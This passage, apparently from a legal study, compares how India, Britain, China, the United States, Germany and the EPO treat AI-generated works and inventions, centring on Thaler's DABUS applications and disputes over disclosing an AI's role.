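The German and Swiss judges had to fit their answer into patent statutes that don't mention machines. In copyright, a few legislatures wrote the middle view into law long before Thaler's cases. Britain adopted a rule for computer-generated works in 1988, and India followed in 1994. Under the Indian rule, the author of such a work is "the person who causes the work to be created". In August 2026, India's Copyright Office applied those words to *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture Thaler had failed to register in the United States. It decided that the picture was original and that Thaler could be the author, but he lost because he refused to name himself as the author.

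### The Indian order on Thaler's picture

Thaler applied to the Copyright Office in the spring of 2022, naming DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. The Office objected in July 2023 that DABUS was not a legal person. His lawyers replied and asked to reschedule a hearing set for March 2024. After hearing nothing for two years, they asked the Delhi High Court (2026) to order a decision. By the time Justice Tushar Rao Gedela heard the case on 9 April 2026, the Office had set a new hearing date for later that month. He asked the Office to decide the application, preferably within eight weeks of that date, and expressed no view on whether an AI can be an author.

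The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, held three hearings and appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, to advise him independently and without pay. He gave his decision on 31 August in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026).

Thaler said he had trained DABUS on thesaurus entries, English sentences and photographs he had taken himself, and had written short descriptions linking the images to the words. By his account, nobody typed a prompt, and DABUS arrived at the final image by itself.

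Pandit began with originality. India's Supreme Court held in 2007, in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*, that a work must not be copied and must show a minimal degree of creativity. The Copyright Office had objected that a neural network only completes statistical patterns and has no aesthetic judgement. Pandit dropped the objection, reasoning that pattern recognition explains how the picture was made but not whether it is copied or commonplace. Nobody had fixed the arrangement of shapes and colours in advance or shown that it reproduced an earlier work. He limited this finding to the material in front of him.

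Nanda and Subramanian have doubts about it. They ask whether the discernment and choice mentioned in the *Modak* ruling can include random variation inside a program or require human judgement. Thaler and Hariharan had a good answer. The Indian Act expressly provides for computer-generated works, and that provision would have very little effect if every such work failed for lack of human judgement.

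The harder question was who had caused the picture. Thaler said DABUS was the immediate cause, since it had produced the final image, and he was only an "upstream" cause. Pandit replied that the Act doesn't distinguish between immediate and upstream causes. Editors, typists and printers all handle a manuscript before it becomes a book, but handling it last doesn't make any of them the author. Thaler had designed and configured the system, supplied the photographs and words, and set the process going. Nobody else had done any of this, and DABUS had not designed itself or chosen its own training. So on Thaler's own account, he had caused the picture.

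Pandit required a person to have a close connection with the particular work, through "creative control" and "proximate and material arrangements". Under this test, owning or designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces. Thaler's argument from ownership therefore failed again, although the decision was otherwise more favorable to him than any American one.

Nanda and Subramanian think Pandit didn't hold Thaler to that standard. Pandit had taken the idea of an author as the "mastermind" of a work from *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, an American case from 2000. The court held that a consultant who had contributed a good deal to the film *Malcolm X* was not an author of it because he had no control over the film as a whole. But when Pandit turned to Thaler, he asked who had initiated the process. Nanda and Subramanian object that starting a process is not the same as controlling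 the expression it produces. They add that work with AI can divide the creative decisions among several people, so the person who starts it may not be the one who shapes the result.

Pandit made creative control part of his own reading of the Act, so he needed to point to something in the picture that Thaler had controlled. The Act does say "causes" rather than "controls", and Pandit said the American cases were only aids to reading it, but neither point removes the requirement he adopted himself. The photographs are the most likely source of that control, but Pandit didn't trace the railway tracks or the portal to any of them. If the same training would have made Thaler the author of any picture DABUS produced, Pandit's test comes close to the ownership rule he had rejected.

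Pandit's reasoning also gives limited help to people who use commercial image generators. Thaler built, trained and ran his system, whereas a company builds and trains a commercial generator and a customer runs it. Pandit said that he was not ruling on every way of creating with AI.

### Why Thaler still lost in India

At the hearing on 24 June, Pandit offered Thaler the chance to name himself as the author. He declined, which is hard to explain if he wanted the copyright. He said the register should record how the picture was really made, and that a human should not get credit for art he might not have had the skill to produce.

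This left Thaler, as in the patent cases, with no way to show how ownership had passed from DABUS to him. Under the Indian Act, the author is the first owner, apart from stated exceptions such as employment, and a transfer needs a signed document. DABUS can't own or sign anything. Pandit called the combination of DABUS as author and Thaler as owner "legally impossible", and pointed out that anyone who wanted a licence for the picture couldn't tell from the register whether Thaler had the right to grant one. Thaler could avoid the problem by naming himself as author, because the copyright would then normally be his from the start.

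Thaler pointed out that a film company can be an author in India, because the Act treats a film's producer as its author. Pandit answered that a company is a legal person before the Act makes it an author. He gave a similar answer to a comparison with Hindu deities, which Thaler's side raised and then largely dropped. Indian law treats some idols as legal persons for limited purposes, and a human representative can act for them. But the idol is a legal person before anyone acts for it, and having someone willing to act for DABUS doesn't make DABUS a legal person.

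As a fallback, Thaler was willing to be listed as the author if the register also included a remark that DABUS had generated the picture. The German judges had allowed a similar addition on a patent form. Pandit refused, mainly because Thaler had made the remark a condition of accepting authorship and had never filed corrected particulars. The Registrar can't rewrite an application for an applicant. Pandit left open whether he would accept a neutral remark that gave DABUS no legal status, if Thaler requested it properly. He also left Thaler free to seek registration with the correct author.

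Before the order, Singhal (2026) argued in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* that the Act's structure and purpose centre on human beings, so it could hardly accommodate an AI author. Pandit's order is consistent with that, since he protected the machine's output only by crediting a human. Thaler has appealed. Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav asked the Copyright Office on 26 November 2026 to respond, and will hear the case further in March 2027 (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

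### The painting app that India registered as a co-author

In November 2020 the Indian Copyright Office registered a picture called *Suryast* with two authors, the lawyer Ankit Sahni and a painting app named RAGHAV. Thaler could not persuade the office to go that far in 2026. Sahni now represents Thaler in Delhi.

ThePrint reports that the Office soon issued a withdrawal notice asking Sahni to clarify RAGHAV's legal status as an author. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Sahni has pursued the matter in Canada. The 2020 registration is weak evidence that Indian law ever allowed an AI author because, like the South African patent, it came without reasons.

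Sahni had a stronger claim to the image than Thaler has to his system's output. Sahni gave the app his own photograph of a sunset, chose Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style, and set how strongly the app should apply it. By Pandit's reasoning, RAGHAV could not be a co-author, but Sahni could probably have been the only author.

### Britain's rule and the originality test

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation, so the term doesn't depend on when an author died.

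The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the rule's origin. Lord Young of Graffham, the minister responsible, told Parliament that no country had tried to deal with artificial intelligence in copyright legislation before, and that he wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. The drafters also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were valuable but not clearly covered by copyright.

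The government thinks the person who makes the "necessary arrangements" when an image generator is used will usually be the one who typed the prompt. A 2006 High Court case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, suggests it is the maker of the software instead. The case concerned the images a computer pool game displayed during play. The judge, David Kitchin (who as Lord Kitchin later wrote the Supreme Court's ruling against Thaler), held that the game's designer had made the arrangements and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. Somebody who describes a picture in words contributes more to its appearance than a pool player does, so the government may well be right, but the company that built the generator could argue that it made the arrangements.

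British courts have had little opportunity to interpret section 9(3). Britain has no copyright register, so Thaler couldn't bring the provision before an official as he did with the Indian rule. A court will interpret it only if somebody copies a computer-generated work and the supposed author sues.

That court would face a more basic problem, because section 9(3) applies only to works that have no human author and are also original. Under the test courts have developed since 1988, largely from EU law, a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation and reflects the author's free choices and "personal touch". A work without a human author can't easily meet that test, so there seems to be nothing for section 9(3) to protect.

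The government doubts that a court would go so far, because Parliament clearly meant the rule to have some effect, but it accepts that nobody knows what an "original" work by a machine would be. A court could look for originality in the picture and then use the statute to determine who counts as its author, as Pandit did in India. Indian judges had set a modest test that he could apply to the work itself. The British test is about the author's personality, so a British judge would probably need a separate test for computer-generated works, and no statute or case provides one.

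The government would prefer to end the problem by abolishing the rule. In a consultation that closed in February 2025, 78 per cent of those who answered the relevant questions in the online survey opposed keeping the protection. That figure is a poor guide to general opinion, because fewer than half of the respondents answered these questions and many responses to the consultation repeated or built on template letters. It is more telling that hardly anyone showed that they relied on section 9(3). OpenAI said its removal would make no difference to the company, which claims no copyright in what its systems produce.

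The economic argument has also changed. In the 1980s a computer-generated work could be difficult and expensive to make, so the promise of copyright might have encouraged someone to make it. Now each additional AI picture costs very little. The government adds that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without any such rule. This suggests that the rule isn't essential, but the countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether the rule has helped.

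In March 2026 the government proposed removing the protection unless evidence of its value emerges. Repeal would mostly affect text and still images produced by a machine alone. AI-generated music and video could keep the separate protection for sound recordings and films, which rewards the producer and requires no human creativity. Work that people create with AI's help would still be protected in the ordinary way. The law firm Slaughter and May's *UK Government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* describes the proposal as a preference, not yet a final decision, so section 9(3) remains in force.

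### Chinese courts and the user's choices

China has no special rule for computer-generated works. Its courts have instead asked whether someone who uses an AI tool can be an author in the ordinary sense, and several have ruled that they can.

The best-known ruling came from the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023. Li Yunkai had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. Liu Yuanchun used the portrait to illustrate a blog post without his permission. Li could show the court his prompts, which listed what he wanted in the picture and what he didn't, and the settings he had changed between versions. The judges held that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement and that the generator was his tool. They ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

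A court in Changshu, near Shanghai, later protected a picture that its creator had generated with AI and then altered in editing software. According to the UK government's summary, two businesses that had used the picture or an adaptation of it had to pay compensation. This claim was easier than Li's, because editing by hand can count as authorship even where prompting does not. A court in Wuhan has also ruled for the user of an image generator.

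Other claimants have since lost. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim over AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. She couldn't produce the original records of how she had adjusted her prompts and settings, and couldn't reproduce the pictures with the generator. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant offered only a reconstruction made afterwards.

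These decisions are compatible with the one in Li's case. The test is still whether the user made creative choices that show in the picture, but the judges now expect proof. They can reasonably ask for records made at the time, since the man who lost in Prague also had only his own word. Asking a user to make the picture again is less reasonable, because image generators start from random noise and even a careful user may fail to repeat a result. Most of these rulings come from trial courts, which don't bind other Chinese judges, so the next claimant can't be sure of the same treatment.

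### The American dispute over prompts

Li would probably have lost in the United States, where the Copyright Office treats prompts as instructions to a machine. *Thaler v. Perlmutter* didn't test this position, because Thaler had told the Office that his machine worked alone.

The Office first dealt with a human claimant over *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book written by Kris Kashtanova and illustrated with Midjourney, another image generator. In February 2023 it cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, summarises this as a rule that selection and modification count while prompts alone do not. Kashtanova got credit for selecting many elements and combining them into a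 book, but the Office gives none for choosing one favourite from a set of generated images.

In January 2025 the Copyright Office published a report on whether copyright covers AI output. It concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then generally available, don't give users enough control to make them authors. People can still get copyright if they arrange AI material creatively or modify it enough. The report added that tools that let a user choose and place individual elements of a picture may give enough control, depending on the case.

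Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition in 2022, and he applied that September to register it as its sole author. The examiner had seen the news coverage and asked how he had made the image. Allen would not reveal his prompts but said they covered the subject, type of scene, tone, colours, composition and period style. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney offered four images, and he could ask for variations on one he liked. He then repaired flaws in the chosen image with Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

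The US Copyright Office accepted that Allen's editing added some authorship of his own. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that he could probably have registered the work if he had disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. Allen refused because he claimed the whole picture.

The government argues that Allen's prompts were ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that Midjourney supplied the expression. It compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, none of which makes the collector the painter. The 624 attempts don't help Allen either, because American copyright doesn't reward effort. The government even counts the number against him, arguing that someone who controlled the image would not have needed so many tries.

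Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on the *Sarony* ruling in favour of a photographer. He says he chose the scene, the elements and the tone, and refined his idea hundreds of times until the picture matched it. The government agrees that using a machine does not rule out copyright, but replies that the photographer in *Sarony* had arranged the scene himself, whereas Allen could only describe what he wanted and see what Midjourney produced.

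The collector is a better comparison than the camera for the system Allen used. There was no sign that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the last one, so each attempt was close to a fresh start. But the number of attempts doesn't settle who the author is. A photographer may take hundreds of pictures of a bird in flight and keep one, and the discarded frames don't prove that the photographer is the author or that somebody else is. Authorship depends on how far each instruction determined the picture, and Allen made this hard to judge by keeping his prompts to himself.

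A ruling against him might not settle much for people using current tools, because the government set aside in a footnote the newer models, released from early 2025, that can revise an existing picture in response to plain English. A user who tells such a model to move the moon to the left and leave everything else alone has made a decision that shows in the result, and enough decisions like that would look more like editing a picture than commissioning one.

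Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen hired Thaler's lawyer in April 2025. That August, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial, and the government made the same request on its own behalf on 16 January 2026. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but there is no sign of one so far.

### What each system requires of the human

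| Country | Who can be the author | What that person must have done | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | The person who caused the work | Made arrangements closely connected with that work; owning the system isn't enough | One order by the Copyright Office, under appeal |
| Britain | The person who made the necessary arrangements | Probably typed the prompt, in the government's view | Barely tested, and the government wants to repeal it |
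| China | The user, as an ordinary author | Made creative choices through prompts, settings or edits, and kept proof | Trial courts have ruled for and against users |
| United States | The person who created the human part | Written, arranged or modified something; prompts alone don't count | The Copyright Office's position, which Allen is challenging |

The Indian and British rules can credit someone who decided nothing about how the picture would look, so they suit Thaler, who says he left the final image to DABUS. Chinese and American law would not help him on the same facts, because both require the work to show the person's own choices. They differ on whether choices expressed in a prompt can meet that requirement. Li won with his prompts and settings, but Allen's hundreds of attempts did not persuade the Copyright Office.

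The Prague picture of two parties signing a contract is a harder case, because the man said he had asked only for that scene with the hands showing. Suppose he could prove he made that request. In Britain he could fairly claim to have made the necessary arrangements, if the originality test did not rule out protection. In India, Pandit's reasoning could support either answer, because the man started the process that led to the picture but neither built nor trained the system. A Chinese court would probably want more choices than one short request contains. The US Copyright Office would refuse to register the picture, though it would register a brochure in which he had arranged the picture with his own text.

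## Whether the human requirement leads applicants to hide the machine's part

Thaler could probably have avoided his British defeat by naming himself as the inventor. At the Supreme Court hearing in March 2023, Lord Kitchin asked Stuart Baran, counsel for the Comptroller, whether the patent office would have objected to that. In the exchange, which the High Court later quoted, Baran said there would have been no objection and "we wouldn't be here today". He explained that the office doesn't ask whether the real inventor was a colleague, or check the electoral roll to see that the named inventor exists.

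Thaler's side concludes that the human requirement encourages applicants to hide a machine's role, because they get a patent if they don't mention the machine but not if they say it made the invention. Defenders of the requirement reply that the law only requires a clear and true statement of who the inventor is, and that applicants may mention AI as long as they don't contradict themselves. It remains unclear what applicants should write if they honestly believe that no human made the invention.

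### Lord Justice Birss's dissent

In the Court of Appeal in 2021, Lord Justice Birss agreed with his two colleagues that an inventor must be a person but, unlike them, thought Thaler had done everything section 13 of the British Act required. That section requires the applicant to identify the person "whom he believes to be the inventor". Thaler believed there was no such person and said so, and nobody suggested that he was hiding one.

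He argued from the history of the form. Under the previous Act, of 1949, a company that applied for a patent on somebody else's invention had to name the inventor and file the inventor's written consent. Critics complained that employers couldn't always tell whose consent they needed and could lose the patent even through an honest mistake. In 1970 a government committee recommended that applicants simply name whoever they believed to be the inventor, and that anyone disputing a patent's ownership do so in separate proceedings.

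Birss read the 1977 Act as carrying out that recommendation. On his view, the form exists to put information on the public record, where anyone with a better claim can see it and challenge the applicant. He relied on a 1987 case, which neither side had mentioned in argument, in which a judge said the office need not be "in any way satisfied" that the applicant's claim is good. The office could still ask why an applicant had named nobody, and could be suspicious of a silly answer. (The judge below had worried about an applicant who named a cat.)

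Birss admitted that, under this reading, nobody might ever test whether owning DABUS gave Thaler any right to the patent. Only a person who claims the patent can challenge his right to it, and if no human invented the container, there may be no such person. Birss thought Parliament had accepted that risk when it simplified the procedure. He found the alternative odd because the office would examine a truthful applicant's claim while accepting a false one at face value.

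Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing answered that the Act requires the applicant to identify a person, which is different from stating a sincere belief about where the invention came from. She would have accepted an applicant who didn't know who the inventor was, but Thaler had asserted that the inventor was not a person, and so had shown on the form that he had no right to apply. IPWatchdog's *DABUS Defeated Again* (2021) reports that Lord Justice Arnold called Thaler's answer "a legal impossibility". Fieldfisher's *Supreme Court rules that an AI machine is not an inventor* reports that Lord Kitchin also rejected Birss's view in the Supreme Court. He held that the office can't investigate an applicant's facts but can act on an obviously defective statement.

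The majority's reading fits the wording better, since it is hard to identify a person by saying there isn't one. But Laing's distinction is uncomfortable because it accepts "I don't know who invented this" and rejects "nobody did", so an applicant who shares Thaler's beliefs would do better to plead ignorance. Birss's reading would remove that advantage. It would also let some people get patents without anyone checking their right to them, though the office doesn't check an ordinary applicant's right either.

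### Thaler names himself in Britain

The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler on 20 December 2023. Two days later he filed a form naming himself as the inventor on a British divisional application he had made in May 2022. A divisional application is split off from an earlier application to keep its filing date.

With the form, Thaler sent a new opening passage for the description, which said that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. He also attached an addendum, which said that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The addendum repeated his earlier account of how the machine had worked alone.

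Andrew Bushell, the official who heard the case, rejected the form in August 2024 because the file showed that Thaler had never believed he was the inventor. On appeal, Thaler said his view of the facts was the same but his understanding of the law had changed. Michael Tappin KC, sitting as a deputy judge of the High Court, pointed out on 1 September 2025 that the Supreme Court had said nothing new about what makes a human an inventor. He accepted that Thaler might have changed his mind even if the reason wasn't logical. He therefore put the earlier forms aside and considered only the papers from December 2023.

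Those papers were enough to decide the case. They said that DABUS had conceived the inventions independently and that the machine, not a person, had recognised them as new and important. Thaler conceded that he wasn't an inventor on traditional criteria, which could only have meant that he had contributed too little to be even a joint inventor. Tappin held that the form was "obviously defective". He compared it to a form on which an applicant lists himself and a Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and the applicant is merely the employer. An official can reject a form like that without investigating.

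Thaler also argued that the law on AI inventions was unsettled, so he could reasonably believe he was the inventor. His possible grounds were that he had trained the system, caused it to produce the result, owned it, or been the first person to appreciate the output. Tappin declined to decide in this case how much a person must contribute. So it is unclear what would have happened if Thaler had described what he and DABUS each did, claimed to be the inventor on that basis, and left out the sentence about traditional criteria.

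Thaler's final complaint was that he was being penalised for his openness. Tappin agreed that an applicant who named himself and didn't mention the AI would have met no objection, but said this couldn't affect the result. He suggested that somebody might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, as he understood the USPTO had done. (Less than three months later, the USPTO withdrew the inventorship guidance that Thaler's side had cited to him.)

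Bosse wrote in IPKat that Thaler seemed to be "the victim of his own honesty". That is partly true, but Thaler did more than disclose how the inventions came about. He also gave his legal opinion that he wasn't the inventor, on papers that claimed he was.

This application would have failed even if the form had not mentioned the machine. Tappin held that the earlier application had lapsed in June 2021, nearly eleven months before Thaler split the new one from it. The new application therefore couldn't keep the earlier filing date, and Bushell thought it highly likely that the published text of the earlier application would stop the inventions from counting as new.

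Tappin refused permission to appeal on 21 November 2025, in a second High Court judgment that described Thaler's grounds as "in places incoherent or misconceived". Thaler, who had changed lawyers, now argued that officials may read only the form, not anything attached to it. He had not raised this before and gave no legal basis for it. He also argued that the inventor is whoever causes something new to be made, which is close to the German view. Tappin couldn't recall anyone making that argument at the hearing and saw no real prospect that it would succeed. Lambert's *The End of DABUS?* says a request to the Court of Appeal might not be "an entirely forlorn cause", because Birss had dissented in that court.

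### Seven statements at the European Patent Office

Thaler also filed a divisional application for the container at the EPO, where he tried seven different statements about the inventor. The first, in June 2022, named DABUS and gave it a street address in Missouri. As an alternative, he said he was unable to identify the inventor. In August he named himself "by virtue of being the owner" of the system. Then, on the day he filed his new British form, he named himself and attached much the same addendum.

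The examiners refused the application in November 2024 (EPO, 2024). Thaler's side had argued that the form and the addendum didn't conflict, because the form gave his lawyer's view of the law and the addendum gave Thaler's own view as a layman. The examiners replied that a representative is responsible for every paper in the file. Thaler had also relied on his duty to be candid with the USPTO, but the examiners said his duties to other offices had no bearing on a European application.

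He appealed, and a board of appeal dismissed the case on 5 February 2026. In its decision, the EPO's *T 0528/25* (2026), the board wrote that the European Patent Convention doesn't exclude inventions made with AI from protection but does require a human inventor, so an invention for which nobody could be named couldn't be protected. The board reasoned that using an AI system always takes some human input or influence, so an applicant can in principle find and name a person who made "a causal contribution". It cited the German and Swiss rulings with approval, but declined to say how large the contribution must be.

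The addendum then undid the designation, which the board said must be clear and consistent because it determines who has the right to the patent. The board treated the addendum as part of the form, so in effect a single document named Thaler as the inventor and described DABUS as having done the inventing. The board could not tell whether Thaler was naming himself, the machine or both.

Thaler had offered a softer addendum, which dropped the remark about traditional criteria and said he "had caused" DABUS to conceive of the invention. The board rejected it because it still described DABUS as the one conceiving. The addendum also said that DABUS had identified what was new and important about the container, which the board called "the core work of an inventor".

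Thaler next stated that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, wording that Germany's highest civil court had accepted in 2024. The board refused this too, partly because the EPO's form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one. The German form also covers sole inventors, and Thaler had expressly stated on it that the inventor was the applicant. This is a weak reason for opposite results, since in both places he named only himself and used the same words about the machine.

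In January 2026 Thaler finally offered a form with only his name on it. The board held that this came too late. At the 2024 hearing, the chairman of the examiners had twice invited him to file a new request, and he had declined both times. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* says the EPO noted that the form would at first sight have solved the problem, but the board said only that it would be too late "even if" it did. Thaler has already filed a further divisional application, according to Just Patent Law (2026), so he may get another chance. But the examiners also objected that the application didn't explain how to make the container's "fractal" wall, and that the container's shape achieved nothing technical that an earlier container didn't.

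*T 0528/25* is the best evidence for defenders of the human requirement. The board distinguished between adding that an AI system helped devise an invention, which is allowed, and casting doubt on the person named. An engineer could safely write "I developed this with an AI system."

But the softer addendum shows the limits of that defence. In it, Thaler removed his legal opinion about himself and left a mostly factual account of what he and the machine had each done. It still failed, partly because he credited the machine with recognising the invention. So an applicant can safely disclose the use of AI, but not that the AI did the work that makes someone an inventor, which is what the public would most want to know.

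### One bracket, four statements

An engineer asked an AI system for a light, strong drone bracket, received a finished lattice design and tested it. The engineer could file four applications in each office that differ only in what they say about the inventor.

| What the application says | Britain | EPO | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system is the inventor | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
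| The engineer is the inventor, but the AI conceived the bracket by itself | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| The engineer is the inventor and caused the AI to generate the bracket | Untested | Fails on the form Thaler used | Passes | Untested and risky |
| The engineer is the inventor | Passes | Should pass | Passes | Passes at first, but a court could later invalidate the patent |

The second statement fails in Europe because it contradicts itself. For much the same reason, the German judges rejected a sentence saying that DABUS had created the invention. No American ruling deals with this exact wording, but American law requires the inventor to have conceived the invention, and the statement says the engineer didn't.

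The effect of the third statement depends on how each country defines an inventor. In Germany, causing the result can be enough to make someone the inventor, so the extra words do no harm. In Britain, Tappin was shown the German wording but set it aside because it belonged to a different statute, and an official might well ask who the "actual deviser" was. In the United States, a competitor could quote the words to attack the patent, since causing a machine to produce a design is not the same as having the idea for it.

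The last statement is the only one that all four offices accept, and it tells the public the least. Under the German test, the engineer may really be the inventor, in which case leaving out the AI is an omission but not a lie. In the United States, the same engineer would probably be claiming a status the law doesn't give. Applicants are therefore most tempted to hide the machine's part where the test for inventorship is strictest, while German applicants have much less to hide.

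### Penalties and the evidence on concealment

Thaler told the EPO that he had added his explanations partly because misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many places, including the United States. Under the US Patent Act, inventors must acknowledge in their declaration that a wilful false statement can lead to a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. An engineer who sincerely thinks that reading and testing the AI's answer was enough to count as inventing may be wrong about the law, but the false statement would not be wilful. Until the courts settle the question, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove that such an engineer had lied, so the greater danger for most applicants is losing the patent.

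In Britain even that danger is small. Counsel for the Comptroller told the Court of Appeal that if Thaler had falsely named himself as the inventor, he would probably have kept his patents. A court can revoke a patent for lack of entitlement only at the request of somebody it has already found to be the rightful owner. A colleague whose idea was stolen could go to court, but there may be nobody who can if a machine invented the thing alone, as Thaler says his did. Birss cited counsel's answer as a reason for officials not to examine whether the named inventor is the real one. He didn't want to import American arguments about fraud on the patent office into British law.

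None of this shows how many applicants hide an AI's contribution. Bosse wrote that others are "certainly" naming people as the inventors of things an AI created, which is a reasonable guess from the incentives, but he gave no figures or examples. The application forms don't help, because an applicant who conceals an AI's work files the same form as one who never used AI. Thaler's cases show that disclosing an AI's role can lead to a refusal, but not how common concealment is, since he wanted a ruling and had little reason to hide anything. In India, he turned down an offer to amend his copyright application for a picture and name himself as the author. Someone who mainly wanted the patent or the copyright would probably have accepted such an offer.

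Better evidence could come from anonymous surveys of inventors and patent attorneys, or from laboratory records that companies must hand over in lawsuits. The duty to identify AI-generated inventions that Tappin raised might also produce some, but only if applicants could answer truthfully without losing their patents. In Britain today, an engineer who ticked a box marked "generated by AI" would lead the office to ask who had devised the bracket, so the engineer would have good reason to leave it blank. Ticking the box would be much safer in Germany, where an applicant can say that an AI system generated the invention and still name the person who set it to work as the inventor.

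## Whether inventions without a human inventor exist and need protection

Applicants have a reason to hide that a machine invented something only if machines do invent. Borthakur recounts that Thaler argued in India that refusing to recognise DABUS would leave a genuine category of inventions outside the patent system. This argument matters only if such inventions exist and leaving them unprotected does some harm. Courts have mostly assumed that they exist and have heard almost no evidence about the harm.

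### What anyone has checked about DABUS

Lord Kitchin wrote in the UK Supreme Court that the question of whether DABUS had created the two inventions had "never been investigated". Officials could not challenge Thaler's factual statements, so the judges treated them as true. Assuming facts is a normal way to decide what a statute means, but it means the judgments are not evidence that DABUS invented anything. Boult Wade Tennant's *AI Inventorship In The UK* (2022) points out that the litigation rested on the assumptions that there was an invention and that the AI had devised it.

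The assumption that there was an invention now looks doubtful, at least for the container, the most famous example of an invention said to have no human inventor. India's patent office found it obvious in 2026, and European examiners objected that its shape had no technical effect that an earlier container didn't already have.

People doubted the machine's role from the start. IPKat's *The first AI inventor* (2019) looked for evidence soon after the project was announced, because an AI able to understand a field and contribute something inventive would be "an incredible advance". *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (2020) found it very uncertain how an AI "autonomously generates" an invention.

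Thaler built and trained DABUS, but says he gave it only "general knowledge in the field". That phrase is puzzling because the two claimed inventions, a food container and an emergency beacon, belong to different fields. If he taught DABUS about containers, it matters which containers and what he told it about them. The training material would show this, but the British courts had no reason to look at it.

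He also told Xie that there were no prompts and that DABUS was "driven by its own subjective feelings". If there were no prompts, nobody can claim to be the inventor for having set the task. The claim about feelings doesn't help the legal argument, because a patent doesn't depend on them, and it would be far harder to prove than the absence of a prompt.

Thaler's account is weakest on who recognised the results. He says the machine identified what was new and important, but by his company's description, DABUS's filters pick out what is unusual for DABUS, whereas a patentable invention must be new to the public. Somebody still had to decide that these two ideas were worth taking to a patent attorney. It would help to know how many ideas DABUS produced in total, because the machine did the selecting if there were only two, but a person probably did if there were ten thousand.

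A court in Seoul was less willing to accept Thaler's account. According to Managing IP's *Can AI be named as an inventor in Korea?*, the judges saw no evidence that "strong AI", able to act beyond the algorithms and data people give it, had emerged. They thought DABUS did not qualify because a human had contributed significantly to its learning, and because a patent attorney had collected its sentences and graphs and rewritten them. The rewriting is weak evidence, since attorneys do the same for human inventors, but the collecting could matter more if it involved choosing among the machine's outputs. The Swiss judges also found that a human had contributed to the result, and Justice Beach in Australia thought the machine was only partly autonomous.

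Thaler could still arrange a better test. Independent observers could record everything DABUS had learned, let it run and rank its own ideas without help, and give the top few to a patent examiner. Success would show what the machine can do now, but not what happened before he filed in 2018.

### When people only check a machine's idea

Thaler's account of DABUS is hard to check, but a hypothetical example shows how the same question could arise with an ordinary AI system. Three computer scientists want a faster way to plan a network. The method must take a list of towns and the price of every possible cable between them, and pick the cables that connect all the towns for the least money.

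Three people put a problem to an AI system, which supplies the main idea for a new algorithm. They verify and simplify it, and record in their notes that the idea came entirely from the machine.

Their claim would be easier to check than Thaler's, because other experts could test the algorithm and the notes would show what the people and the machine each contributed. It would also be more modest, since these three chose the goal and checked the answer, while Thaler says nobody even gave DABUS a problem.

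Nobody can patent mathematics as such. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Intellectual property and investment in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that in Britain an algorithm needs a technical effect to be patentable. Suppose the three build the algorithm into a controller that reroutes a telephone network when a cable fails, and a patent office accepts this as a technical effect.

In Abbott and Thaler's view, the patent application would name the AI system as the inventor, and the company that owned the system would get the patent unless a contract gave it to the users.

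In the United States, the three would struggle to qualify as inventors. Checking someone else's idea doesn't count as conceiving it, and a competitor would use their notes against them in court. If they had replaced one of the machine's steps with a simpler one of their own, they could claim to have conceived that step, but hardly the whole method.

In Germany they could probably name themselves as inventors, like the engineer with the bracket, and their case would be stronger than the engineer's because checking this result would take expertise. A rival could still argue that their influence on the result was too small. The Swiss view that favours whoever recognises the invention would help them even more.

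The same algorithm could therefore count as an invention with no human inventor in one country and as the work of three people in another. The number of inventions without a human inventor depends on each country's legal test as well as on what machines can do.

Automation can also remove the checking. In *The Hidden Trap in AI Innovation*, Kim and Block (2026) imagine a laboratory platform that proposes experiments, has robots run them, analyzes the results and repeats the process until it finds an enzyme mutation that raises activity twenty-fold. A new enzyme is much easier to patent than an algorithm. Whoever set the platform up for that enzyme would have a fair claim to be the inventor under the German test, but under the American test there may be no inventor unless a scientist had that mutation in mind.

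Kim and Block worry that companies won't be able to prove what the human invented. Sisvel's *Patent law is falling behind the AI invention revolution* notes that saved prompts and answers may instead show that the decisive step first appeared in the AI's response and that the person only selected or verified it. Such records could establish whether an ordinary invention had a human inventor, which nobody has established for the inventions attributed to DABUS.

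### What a patent would pay for

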